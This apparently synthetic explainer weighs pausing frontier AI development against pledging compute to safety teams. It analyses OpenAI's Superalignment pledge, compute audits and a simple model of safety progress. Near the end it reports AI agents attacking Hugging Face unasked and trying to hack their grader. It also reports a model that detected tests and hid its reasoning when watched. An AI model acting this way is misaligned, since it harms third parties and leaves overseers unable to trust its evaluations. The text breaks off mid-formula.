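# Pausing frontier AI research or giving safety teams more compute

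## The two proposals and where the choice between them came from

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and leaders of some of these companies have said they could lose control of what they build. Two proposals for reducing that danger have competed since 2023. One is the compute pledge, a company's promise to give safety work a stated amount or share of its computing power. The other is the pause, a temporary halt to some stated part of the work that makes models more capable.

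Both proposals are meant to help alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and to show that they do. A company's safety team does this research, evaluates models for dangerous abilities, and builds safeguards. Capabilities research is meant to make models able to do more, whether by training larger ones or finding better algorithms. A compute pledge changes how a company divides its machines between the two kinds of research, while a pause gives the safety team more time before a more capable model arrives.

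### How developers build a frontier model, and where the compute goes

Compute is the computing capacity used to train, run or experiment on AI models. People measure it in chips, chip-hours or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could cap training, treats the total number of training operations as a key determinant of what a large model can do.

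A developer uses compute in three stages. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) describes the first, pretraining, as the most expensive and the longest. The developer runs an enormous body of text through a neural network, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). A training program compares each prediction with the real token and adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly better. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take several thousand advanced chips weeks to perform.

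The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program or answering a question. A person, another model or an automatic test scores each attempt, and the training program makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. Producing the attempts uses much of the compute at this stage. In the last stage, deployment, the developer runs the finished model for customers and its own staff. Running a model costs far less per token than training it, but the total cost grows with every user, and staff can use the model to help design its successor.

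Capabilities researchers use compute at all of these stages. They also train many small models to find out which changes to the algorithms are worth a full-scale run. These small runs matter to anyone who wants to stop progress because they help improve the algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, attributes rising capability to both more compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

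Alignment researchers use the same machines for different purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new alignment team that would use AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge unaided. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings, and it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. Its main goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, which OpenAI could then run in great numbers. This goal explains why a safety team might want thousands of chips. Compute adds research labour directly if an AI system can do a researcher's job; otherwise, it mostly speeds up experiments for the same small group of people.

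### The exchange of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people have since signed the letter.

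The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. Outside experts would audit the protocols, and systems that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work to make existing systems more accurate, interpretable and aligned would continue. The signatories cited human cloning and changes to the human germline as precedents for society holding back a technology. Reason (2023), an American libertarian magazine, objected that such confidence in advance would require nearly perfect foresight, which people do not have. No leading laboratory agreed to the six-month pause.

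OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then. People who spoke to Fortune (2024) said the company never came close to keeping that promise. In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer or control a potentially superintelligent system.

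Later that month Liron Shapira, the founder and chief executive of Relationship Hero, answered in a column for The Information, a technology news site, headlined *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. A company could in principle adopt both remedies, but the word "instead" presented them as alternatives. The advice to pause settles very little without more detail.

### What counts as a pause

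People have used "pause" for both a six-week delay of one training run and a treaty that might last decades. Such proposals differ in what stops, who stops, for how long, and what lets work resume.

Many proposals would stop only large training runs. The 2023 letter set the limit at systems more powerful than GPT-4, which is awkward to apply because a developer does not know exactly how powerful a model will be before training it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* bases the limit on training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. Such a rule would still allow small experiments, so researchers could keep using them to look for better algorithms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore accepts that governments may have to restrict algorithmic research as well. It also distinguishes between limits on training, post-training (which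 includes reinforcement learning) and inference (running finished models). Only limits on inference help once a dangerous model exists.

A company that withholds a new model from customers can still use it to develop the next one, so halting only releases may reduce the company's sales without slowing its research much. In November 2026, Anthropic promised to restrict internal use instead, by keeping each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days after training, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The "Halt" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is much broader and would cover both the development and deployment of frontier systems everywhere.

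Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee who writes about alignment in a personal capacity, separates restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that several exercise together. A developer acting alone may be "burning a lead". If it is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it can stop for up to six months before the rival catches up. Or it may drop out of the race, perhaps while still publishing safety research for others to use. In both cases the developers who keep going still pose the danger. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made that complaint when OpenAI held back a model in August 2026, telling Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Collective restraint can come from an agreement among companies, a national law or a treaty. Carlsmith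 is comparatively hopeful about national law and finds the international case the hardest.

A pause can end on a date or on a condition. A conditional pause is a commitment to stop when a stated threshold is crossed and to start again when stated safeguards exist. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, contains such a commitment. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the law on interrupting AI systems, quotes the company's promise to "halt further development" at the level it labels Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording matters because specifying safeguards is less than having them in place. Other proposals combine a date with a condition. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. States could withdraw in extraordinary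 circumstances.

Signatories of a 2025 Future of Life Institute statement asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Carlsmith doubts that such high standards are wise, because waiting also has risks. He puts the yearly chance of death for a person now alive at 0.75%, and the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay would have to lower the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points to be worthwhile, depending on whose interests one counts. He thinks the first years of a pause would easily meet this threshold, but later decades might not. On this view, development should resume when another year of delay would add too little safety to justify the wait, which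 could be well before anyone has proof that the next model is safe.

### Slowdowns and bans

A slowdown reduces the rate of capability progress without stopping it. Since the summer of 2026 most people in the industry have called this "pacing", which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing lets training and technical progress continue but makes companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as both infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that his company was then delaying the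 pretraining of its next model until at least January. The labels that companies choose are a poor guide, because by the four questions above this delay was a pause, in which one company stopped one activity for some weeks, with an extension if security had not improved enough.

A full stop and a slowdown can gain the same amount of time. If progress is otherwise steady, stopping for one year delays every later model by a year, and so does running at half speed for two years. During a slowdown, though, researchers keep getting new models, which may bring new evidence and new dangers. Häggström (2026) firmly rejects a slowdown in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who proposes to brake from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop the car.

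A permanent ban has no planned end. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found the 2023 letter too weak and wrote in *Time* that "we need to shut it all down". Reason quoted him in an article criticizing both the letter and his position. The 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition but names the conditions for lifting it, which makes it, in form, a conditional pause of unknown length.

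### The argument in four premises

The case for preferring a pause to a compute pledge rests on four claims:

1. Safety work is behind. Present methods are not good enough for the models that developers expect to build next.
2. Time limits safety work more than compute does, so an extra year would advance it further than extra chips would.
3. Researchers can use the time gained by a pause well.
4. A pause can be made to hold. Enough developers would stop, others could check that they had, and the end of the pause would not undo the gain.

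Developers now grant much of the first premise. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. How far safety work lags is less clear. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing, estimates that adequate information security could take years to build. It gives no date for the breakthroughs that alignment science needs, and says even decades might not be enough. A one-year gap would call for a very different pause from a thirty-year gap. It is also unclear what test would show that safety work had caught up.

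The case for a pause over a pledge of compute depends on whether safety work needs more time, which someone can doubt even if they accept that safety is behind. Amodei came to believe it does in 2026, when he wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer sufficient and that prevention needed time to keep up. Carlsmith argues that time would matter even if AI systems did most of the alignment research. OpenAI's 2023 plan supports the opposite view, since an automated researcher could use more compute to do something close to extra years of work. The answer depends largely on how much safety work is serial, meaning that its steps must follow one another, because adding resources does little to shorten serial work.

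Amodei thinks a pause at the time of the 2023 open letter would have made little sense, because the models of that day could not deceive or act on their own to any significant degree. Studying them for such risks, in his view, was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He believes that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists more careful operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and longer testing as the uses he has in mind for that time. His argument leaves open whether lessons from today's models would apply to later, stranger ones, and whether a halt would deprive alignment researchers of the systems they most need to study.

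Whether a pause can hold depends on rivals as much as on research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not yet exist. It asks the United States government to support an international effort to build them. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and Khan similarly propose preparing the means of slowing down now and deciding later whether to use them. Both positions assume that governments could build such tools in time and that rivals would submit to them. Unused chips, algorithms and ideas also pile up during a pause, and this overhang could let developers make up the lost ground quickly once it ends.

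## What compute pledges promise and how they have fared

One argument for a compute pledge is that safety experiments need a lot of compute. A team that deliberately trains misaligned models, as OpenAI planned to, has to repeat the work for each kind of misalignment and for each larger model. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so experiments on small models are not enough. OpenAI also planned to spend "vast amounts of compute" on its automated alignment researcher.

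Safety teams compete with other teams for chips. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits to start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Several unnamed people close to the company said that executives had often refused researchers who did not work on language models, or had granted them too little to validate their work. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the claim that the company was neglecting long-term research, which he said still received most of its compute. The dispute was not specifically about safety teams, and alignment researchers usually do work on language models. But any group whose results will not appear in the next product has to keep requesting compute from people who are also responsible for revenue. A compute pledge is supposed to settle a team's share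 in advance.

A company can also pledge safety compute on its own, without closing anything down. How much it gives up depends on where the compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides a growing stock of compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, so extra safety compute has to come from the other two. If it comes from customers, they get less service, but each new capability arrives on the same date as before. If it comes from capabilities research, the pledge is also a slowdown, because each new capability arrives later and safety knowledge has longer to build up first.

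In Gan's baseline results, taking the compute from customers and spending it early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better. So, within the model's limits on lost service and delay, a company could get nearly all the available safety without slowing down. The starting probabilities are inputs, though, and the model assumes that safety compute builds knowledge that lowers later danger. Someone who thinks safety research lacks time more than chips would dispute how much knowledge the extra compute produces.

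### The wording of OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 has the longest public record. The company promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount", as reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Whether he was right depends on the phrase "secured to date", which limits the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

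"Secured to date" fixes the base at July 2023, so chips that OpenAI acquired later do not add to the promise. Many people overlooked this. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, described a pledge of 20% of the company's computing resources, which sounds like a fifth of whatever OpenAI owns. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could cover only the chips that OpenAI was already running or include capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver later.

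"Over the next four years" is ambiguous because compute can mean a stock of chips or an amount of work done on them. Setting aside a fifth of OpenAI's chips for four years would give alignment researchers four times as much compute as spreading a fifth of one year's computing over the same period. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, cites a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever told its members which OpenAI meant. The promise might have been 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

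An invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose the fleet could do 100 units of computing a year when OpenAI made the promise, and its capacity triples every year. The table gives the share of the whole fleet that alignment research would receive.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of fleet (units) | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
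| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the current fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A fifth of the growing fleet is 800 units over the four years, ten times the total from 20 units a year and forty times the total from 5 a year. Slower growth would narrow the gap, but any fixed quantity becomes a smaller share of a growing fleet while the models become more capable.

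OpenAI was also vague about who would get the compute. The summary at the top of its announcement introduced the new Superalignment team and the 20% together, so readers naturally took the team to be the recipient. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many other teams to contribute. Strictly, it promised the compute to a research problem. It described its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation, as separate and additional. The announcement contained no yearly schedule and no plan to publish how much compute the researchers received.

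### What the team received

The best evidence from a named person comes from Leike, who wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). The shortage is hard to doubt because he had co-led the team and was publicly criticizing a former employer, but he gave no figure for it.

The claim that OpenAI fell far short of 20% comes from anonymous sources. Half a dozen of them told Kahn that the team received an ordinary compute budget, reassessed each quarter, that never came near a fifth of the July 2023 total. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. The sources said executives routinely refused these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, reportedly delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology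 officer, reportedly took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The sources withheld their names because they feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested equity from leavers who criticised it. The sources may also have sympathised with the team, since Kahn describes them only as familiar with its work. Five backed Leike's account and said that access to compute worsened after November 2023. That month Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Another source insisted that the shortage had existed from the start. Several thought that in Sutskever the team had lost the only member with enough influence to get chips for it. If they are right, the team's compute depended on his standing at OpenAI and hardly at all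 on the public promise.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute.

A lower and more precise figure appeared in April 2026, when The New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Tech Brew does not attribute the percentage to a particular person or document, or specify whether it refers to the fleet of July 2023 or a later, larger one. The figure fits what Kahn's sources described,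 but it is less certain than the fact that the team was short of compute.

Even so, these accounts do not quite prove that OpenAI broke its pledge. A team that received 1% in its first year would be on course under the schedule that leaves most of the compute to the fourth year, and the four years do not end until July 2027. The pledge has a serious fault, because OpenAI could keep it while giving alignment researchers almost nothing for three years, even though in Gan's baseline the best time to spend customer-funded compute on safety is early.

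Sutskever's departure became public the same week Leike resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which was less than a year old, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company described the change as a way to bring alignment researchers into its wider research arm instead of isolating them. That argument has some merit, because researchers who work beside the people building a model can influence it sooner. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The reorganization also left the compute pledge with no obvious recipient, so nobody was responsible for noticing a shortfall.

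### How OpenAI came to read its own pledge

Two months later, five United States senators asked OpenAI about the promise in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). They asked whether the company still planned to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to research on AI safety, and requested the actual percentage only if it did not, so OpenAI could avoid giving a number by answering yes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years.

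Altman then restated the commitment in a social media post, reproduced by NDTV, as at least 20% of "the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company". He left out the 2023 announcement's words "secured to date", which makes the promise sound larger. He also widened its purpose from aligning superintelligence to all safety work, which makes it much easier to keep. OpenAI can fairly point out that it always expected several teams to contribute. Its case for counting all safety work is weaker, because in 2023 it described work on the safety of current products as something extra.

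A company could largely meet a promise about "safety efforts" by spending compute on monitoring, with no new chips for alignment researchers. An unrelated figure from 2026 illustrates how much compute monitoring can use. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Such monitoring helps to catch a model that misbehaves, but it is not research into how to build one that does not, and a company that runs more models needs more of it just to maintain the same coverage.

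### The one-third proposal and what companies disclose

Some researchers have asked for more than 20%. In a 2024 article in *Science*, neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. That money would pay for salaries and data as well as chips, and "ethical use" includes much that is unrelated to losing control of AI. But the proposal avoids the worst problem with OpenAI's wording, because safety funding would grow with the research budget.

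For years nobody outside the companies could tell how far they were from such a target. Anthropic published an estimate on 17 September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If compute is a fair stand-in for budget, that is less than a fifth of what Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for.

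Press reports disagree on what Anthropic measured. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring". EconoTimes reported the 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research and development. Scripps News probably combined two separate figures, and it changed the base from research compute to all compute. The EconoTimes version is more specific and more plausible. Either way, the estimate is Anthropic's own and covers a single week. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements like these from inside the company.

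Staff numbers are a little easier to find. After the leading laboratories declined to provide figures, a columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but did not provide their own figures. Anthropic said many people outside dedicated safety teams also work on reducing risk.

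Anthropic measured its safety effort by staff in November 2026, when it announced that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. These moves may well matter more than a compute pledge, since experienced engineers are scarce. But a head count does not show whether the people who moved got enough chips to work with.

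Researchers outside frontier AI companies have far less compute, and grants supply some of it. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million backed by several governments, companies and charities. Amazon Web Services contributed an offer of up to £5 million of cloud computing. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per advanced chip, £5 million would rent roughly 300 chips for a year. Company executives cannot divert such a grant to product work halfway through a project, and the recipients are free to publish. However, recipients usually cannot train the newest models or inspect their internals, so outside grants do not replace compute inside a frontier company.

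### What a checkable pledge has to fix

OpenAI could instead have promised to give its head of alignment control of 20% of all the computing it did in every quarter until July 2027, measured in units of one standard chip. The promise could have included a public list of the kinds of work the computing was for and a requirement that an outside auditor report whether OpenAI complied. This would have cost far more than the promise OpenAI made, and it would have been clear within three months whether the company was keeping it.

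Even when everyone accepts the same accounts, safety's share of compute depends on which total it is measured against. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a method for reporting how a company uses its compute and illustrates it with an invented company. That company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research, 4% for classifiers that check for misuse and 21% for serving customers, including a small part that feeds back into training. The remaining 7% is idle. If all the other research is safety research, safety gets 4% of total compute but about 6% of research compute. Unless the pledge specifies which total to use, the company can report whichever figure sounds better. Chips also differ in speed, so Dean and Larsen would convert them all to a common unit such as the Nvidia H100. Otherwise, a company could meet its target by giving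 safety teams its oldest machines.

A quarterly minimum would stop a company from leaving most of the pledged compute to the end. The company would need to report at least quarterly, and Dean and Larsen suggest every two weeks. Data from a single week chosen by the company is weak evidence, because the split between teams can change a lot when a large training run starts or finishes.

A pledge should also state where the compute will come from, because otherwise nobody can predict whether it will slow development. In Gan's model, taking safety compute from capabilities research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not. The AI Futures Project would set minimum shares for both customers and transparent safety research, so a company below the safety minimum could not reach it simply by cutting its customers' share.

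A pledge also depends on who controls the chips. At OpenAI, the executives who had promised the compute also decided each request for it, so a refusal looked like ordinary budgeting. If the head of alignment had controlled the 20% as his own budget, any refusal would have clearly broken the pledge. That arrangement works only while his post exists. OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which cites the Financial Times. Senior staff in separate teams took over parts of its work. A pledge needs to name who inherits the budget if the company reorganises.

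Defining safety work is the hardest part of writing a compute pledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as alignment research, and Leike helped invent it. Salib notes that it is also credited with making language models useful for chat. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. That closes the most tempting loophole, but it would exclude some of the most useful alignment work, and they concede that the boundary has many awkward cases. Their remaining category is also broader than safety, because it includes research that improves neither capabilities nor safety. A pledge would need its own list of eligible work, with monitoring and product filters reported separately. Gan finds little disadvantage in fixing a share of compute before anyone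 knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

Finally, someone outside the company has to check its compute figures. Under Dean and Larsen's method, the company logs every job with its owner, chips, running time, and code or data. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into categories, and a third-party auditor verifies the published totals. The company also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category so readers can judge the sorting. Dean and Larsen want these reports to carry legal liability, for instance as part of a company's financial disclosures, so executives have a reason to find errors before the auditor does.

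Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version of the audit would withstand a company determined to cheat. Such a company could label capabilities research as something else, or run it on computers outside the accounts. A company that reports 20 units of safety work out of 100 is really devoting 10% to safety if it uses another 100 units elsewhere. With further safeguards, they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, auditors could distinguish a company that gives safety 20% from one that gives it 2%. They could not confirm the 4% in Dean and Larsen's own example, because it is smaller than the possible error.

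## Why extra time may be worth more than extra compute

Suppose a company expects that in 24 months it will build a model it cannot reliably control. If it gives its safety team four times as much compute, the team can run more experiments, but the dangerous model still arrives in 24 months. If every developer stops capabilities research for a year, the model arrives in 36 months, and the safety team has an extra year for its experiments and the rest of its work.

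The contrast is weaker if the extra compute comes out of capabilities research, since that delays the dangerous model as well.

### Amodei's argument for pacing

Amodei came to accept a version of this argument in September 2026. He said his company had always put a substantial part of its efforts into reducing risk, but two developments persuaded him that this was no longer enough.

One was the speed of progress. He believes AI progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If capabilities research accelerates and safety research does not, less safety work will be done for each new model. A company would then have to keep raising its safety budget just to stop safety research from falling further behind.

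The other was an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and they also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the danger grows with capabilities even if alignment gets no worse, so safety work has to stay ahead of capabilities.

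The 6-to-12-month figure is a worry, not a measured forecast. Amodei also has a commercial interest in how developers slow down. He argues that coordinated pacing would let them do safety work without losing commercial advantage, and a slowdown by Anthropic alone would not protect it that way.

More chips would help some of his four uses for the extra time much more than others. One use, which he calls operational excellence, is running training and tests without avoidable mistakes, such as leaving an agent connected to systems it should not reach. Engineers do that work, and extra chips hardly help them. Operational excellence may also be insufficient. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but considers even the best standards Anthropic offers "woefully inadequate".

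Alignment and interpretability research use far more compute, but they also need people to have the right ideas about what to look for.

Safety testing is the clearest example of a problem that more chips cannot solve. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra recognised about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behaviour there proved little. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe. With ten times as many chips, they could have run the same tests ten times as often, but each result would have been just as doubtful. They needed a different kind of test, which someone would first have had to invent.

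Neither Amodei nor Lifland (2026) expects money alone to be enough, but Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, Lifland says he does not believe developers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the research.

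### A simple model of safety progress

A little algebra shows what the choice between time and compute depends on. Write P for the progress a safety team makes, C for its compute, and T for the time left before a dangerous model arrives. Progress is the rate of work multiplied by the time, and the rate grows as compute to the power a:

P = k × Cᵃ × T

The constant k stands for everything else that affects the rate, such as the number and skill of the researchers. The exponent a measures how much compute matters. If a is 0, extra chips have no effect on the rate, and if a is 1, doubling the chips doubles it. For values in between, each doubling of compute raises the rate by the same percentage but takes twice as many new chips as the doubling before.

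With 24 months left, a 12-month pause multiplies T, and therefore progress, by 1.5. Quadrupling safety compute multiplies progress by 4 to the power a. The table compares the two multipliers for four values of a.

| Exponent a | Progress with fourfold compute | Extra months that would achieve the same | Compute needed to match a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 times | about 4 | 58 times as much |
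| 0.3 | 1.52 times | about 12 | 3.9 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 24 | 2.3 times as much |
| 0.7 | 2.64 times | about 39 | 1.8 times as much |

The pause is better only if a is below about 0.29. At a = 0.3 the two options are almost equal, because fourfold compute is worth about 12 extra months. At a = 0.7 it is worth about 39 months, which is more than any short pause would add. The constant k cancels out of the comparison, so the belief that safety research is very unproductive is a reason to doubt both proposals but not to prefer either.

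A pause of fixed length also compares better with extra compute when the danger is closer, because compute multiplies the remaining months while a pause adds to them. If nine months remain, the middle of Amodei's range for the dangerous swarm, a 12-month pause would extend them to 21 and multiply progress by 2.3. To match that without a pause, a company would need 3.4 times as much compute at a = 0.7 and about 17 times as much at a = 0.3.

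Seventeen times is also close to the most that some companies could manage. Anthropic estimated that it gave safety 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. A developer starting from that share could multiply its safety compute by about 17 if it used all its research compute for safety. It would then be doing no capabilities research, so making the largest possible increase from existing research compute would mean pausing.

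All of these figures are illustrative, and the formula fails in several ways. It assumes a is constant, although a team with hardly any chips gains more from the next thousand than a team with plenty. It assumes progress adds up smoothly, although a team that has solved nine of ten necessary problems may still have no protection. It also assumes k is constant, but a pause could lower k if good researchers left, or keep it from rising if the team has to wait longer for better models to study. T depends on every developer, so it may hardly change if one company stops while its rivals continue.

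The formula has no unit for safety progress, either. Gan (2026) supplies one in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measuring safety knowledge by how much it lowers the monthly chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed limit allows, so researchers have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Even if a company uses all its compute for safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months.

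The scenario allows 30 months, with 18 months of development at full speed and a 12-month delay. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the task would take more than 34 months, and no division of compute could meet the limit in time. This result comes partly from the equations, in which the speed of learning depends on safety's share of the compute and not on the number of chips, so adding chips does not shorten the 17.2 months. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

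Gan also shows that a company can gain compute by waiting. The scenario assumes that a company's fleet of chips doubles every six months, so a company that starts its planned capabilities research a year late has four times as many chips. It can then follow the original plan step by step with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. With productivity as assumed, the plan of this kind that keeps within the danger limit and meets the deadline with the smallest loss to customers begins with 7.5 months of safety research alone. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service. The plan works only if the company can keep buying chips while it has no new model to sell.

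### Amdahl's law

In the formula, extra compute goes on helping without limit. Amdahl's law sets a ceiling. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, put the argument forward in 1967 about programs that run on many processors at once. If s is the serial share of a job, and the rest goes n times as fast with n times the resources, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

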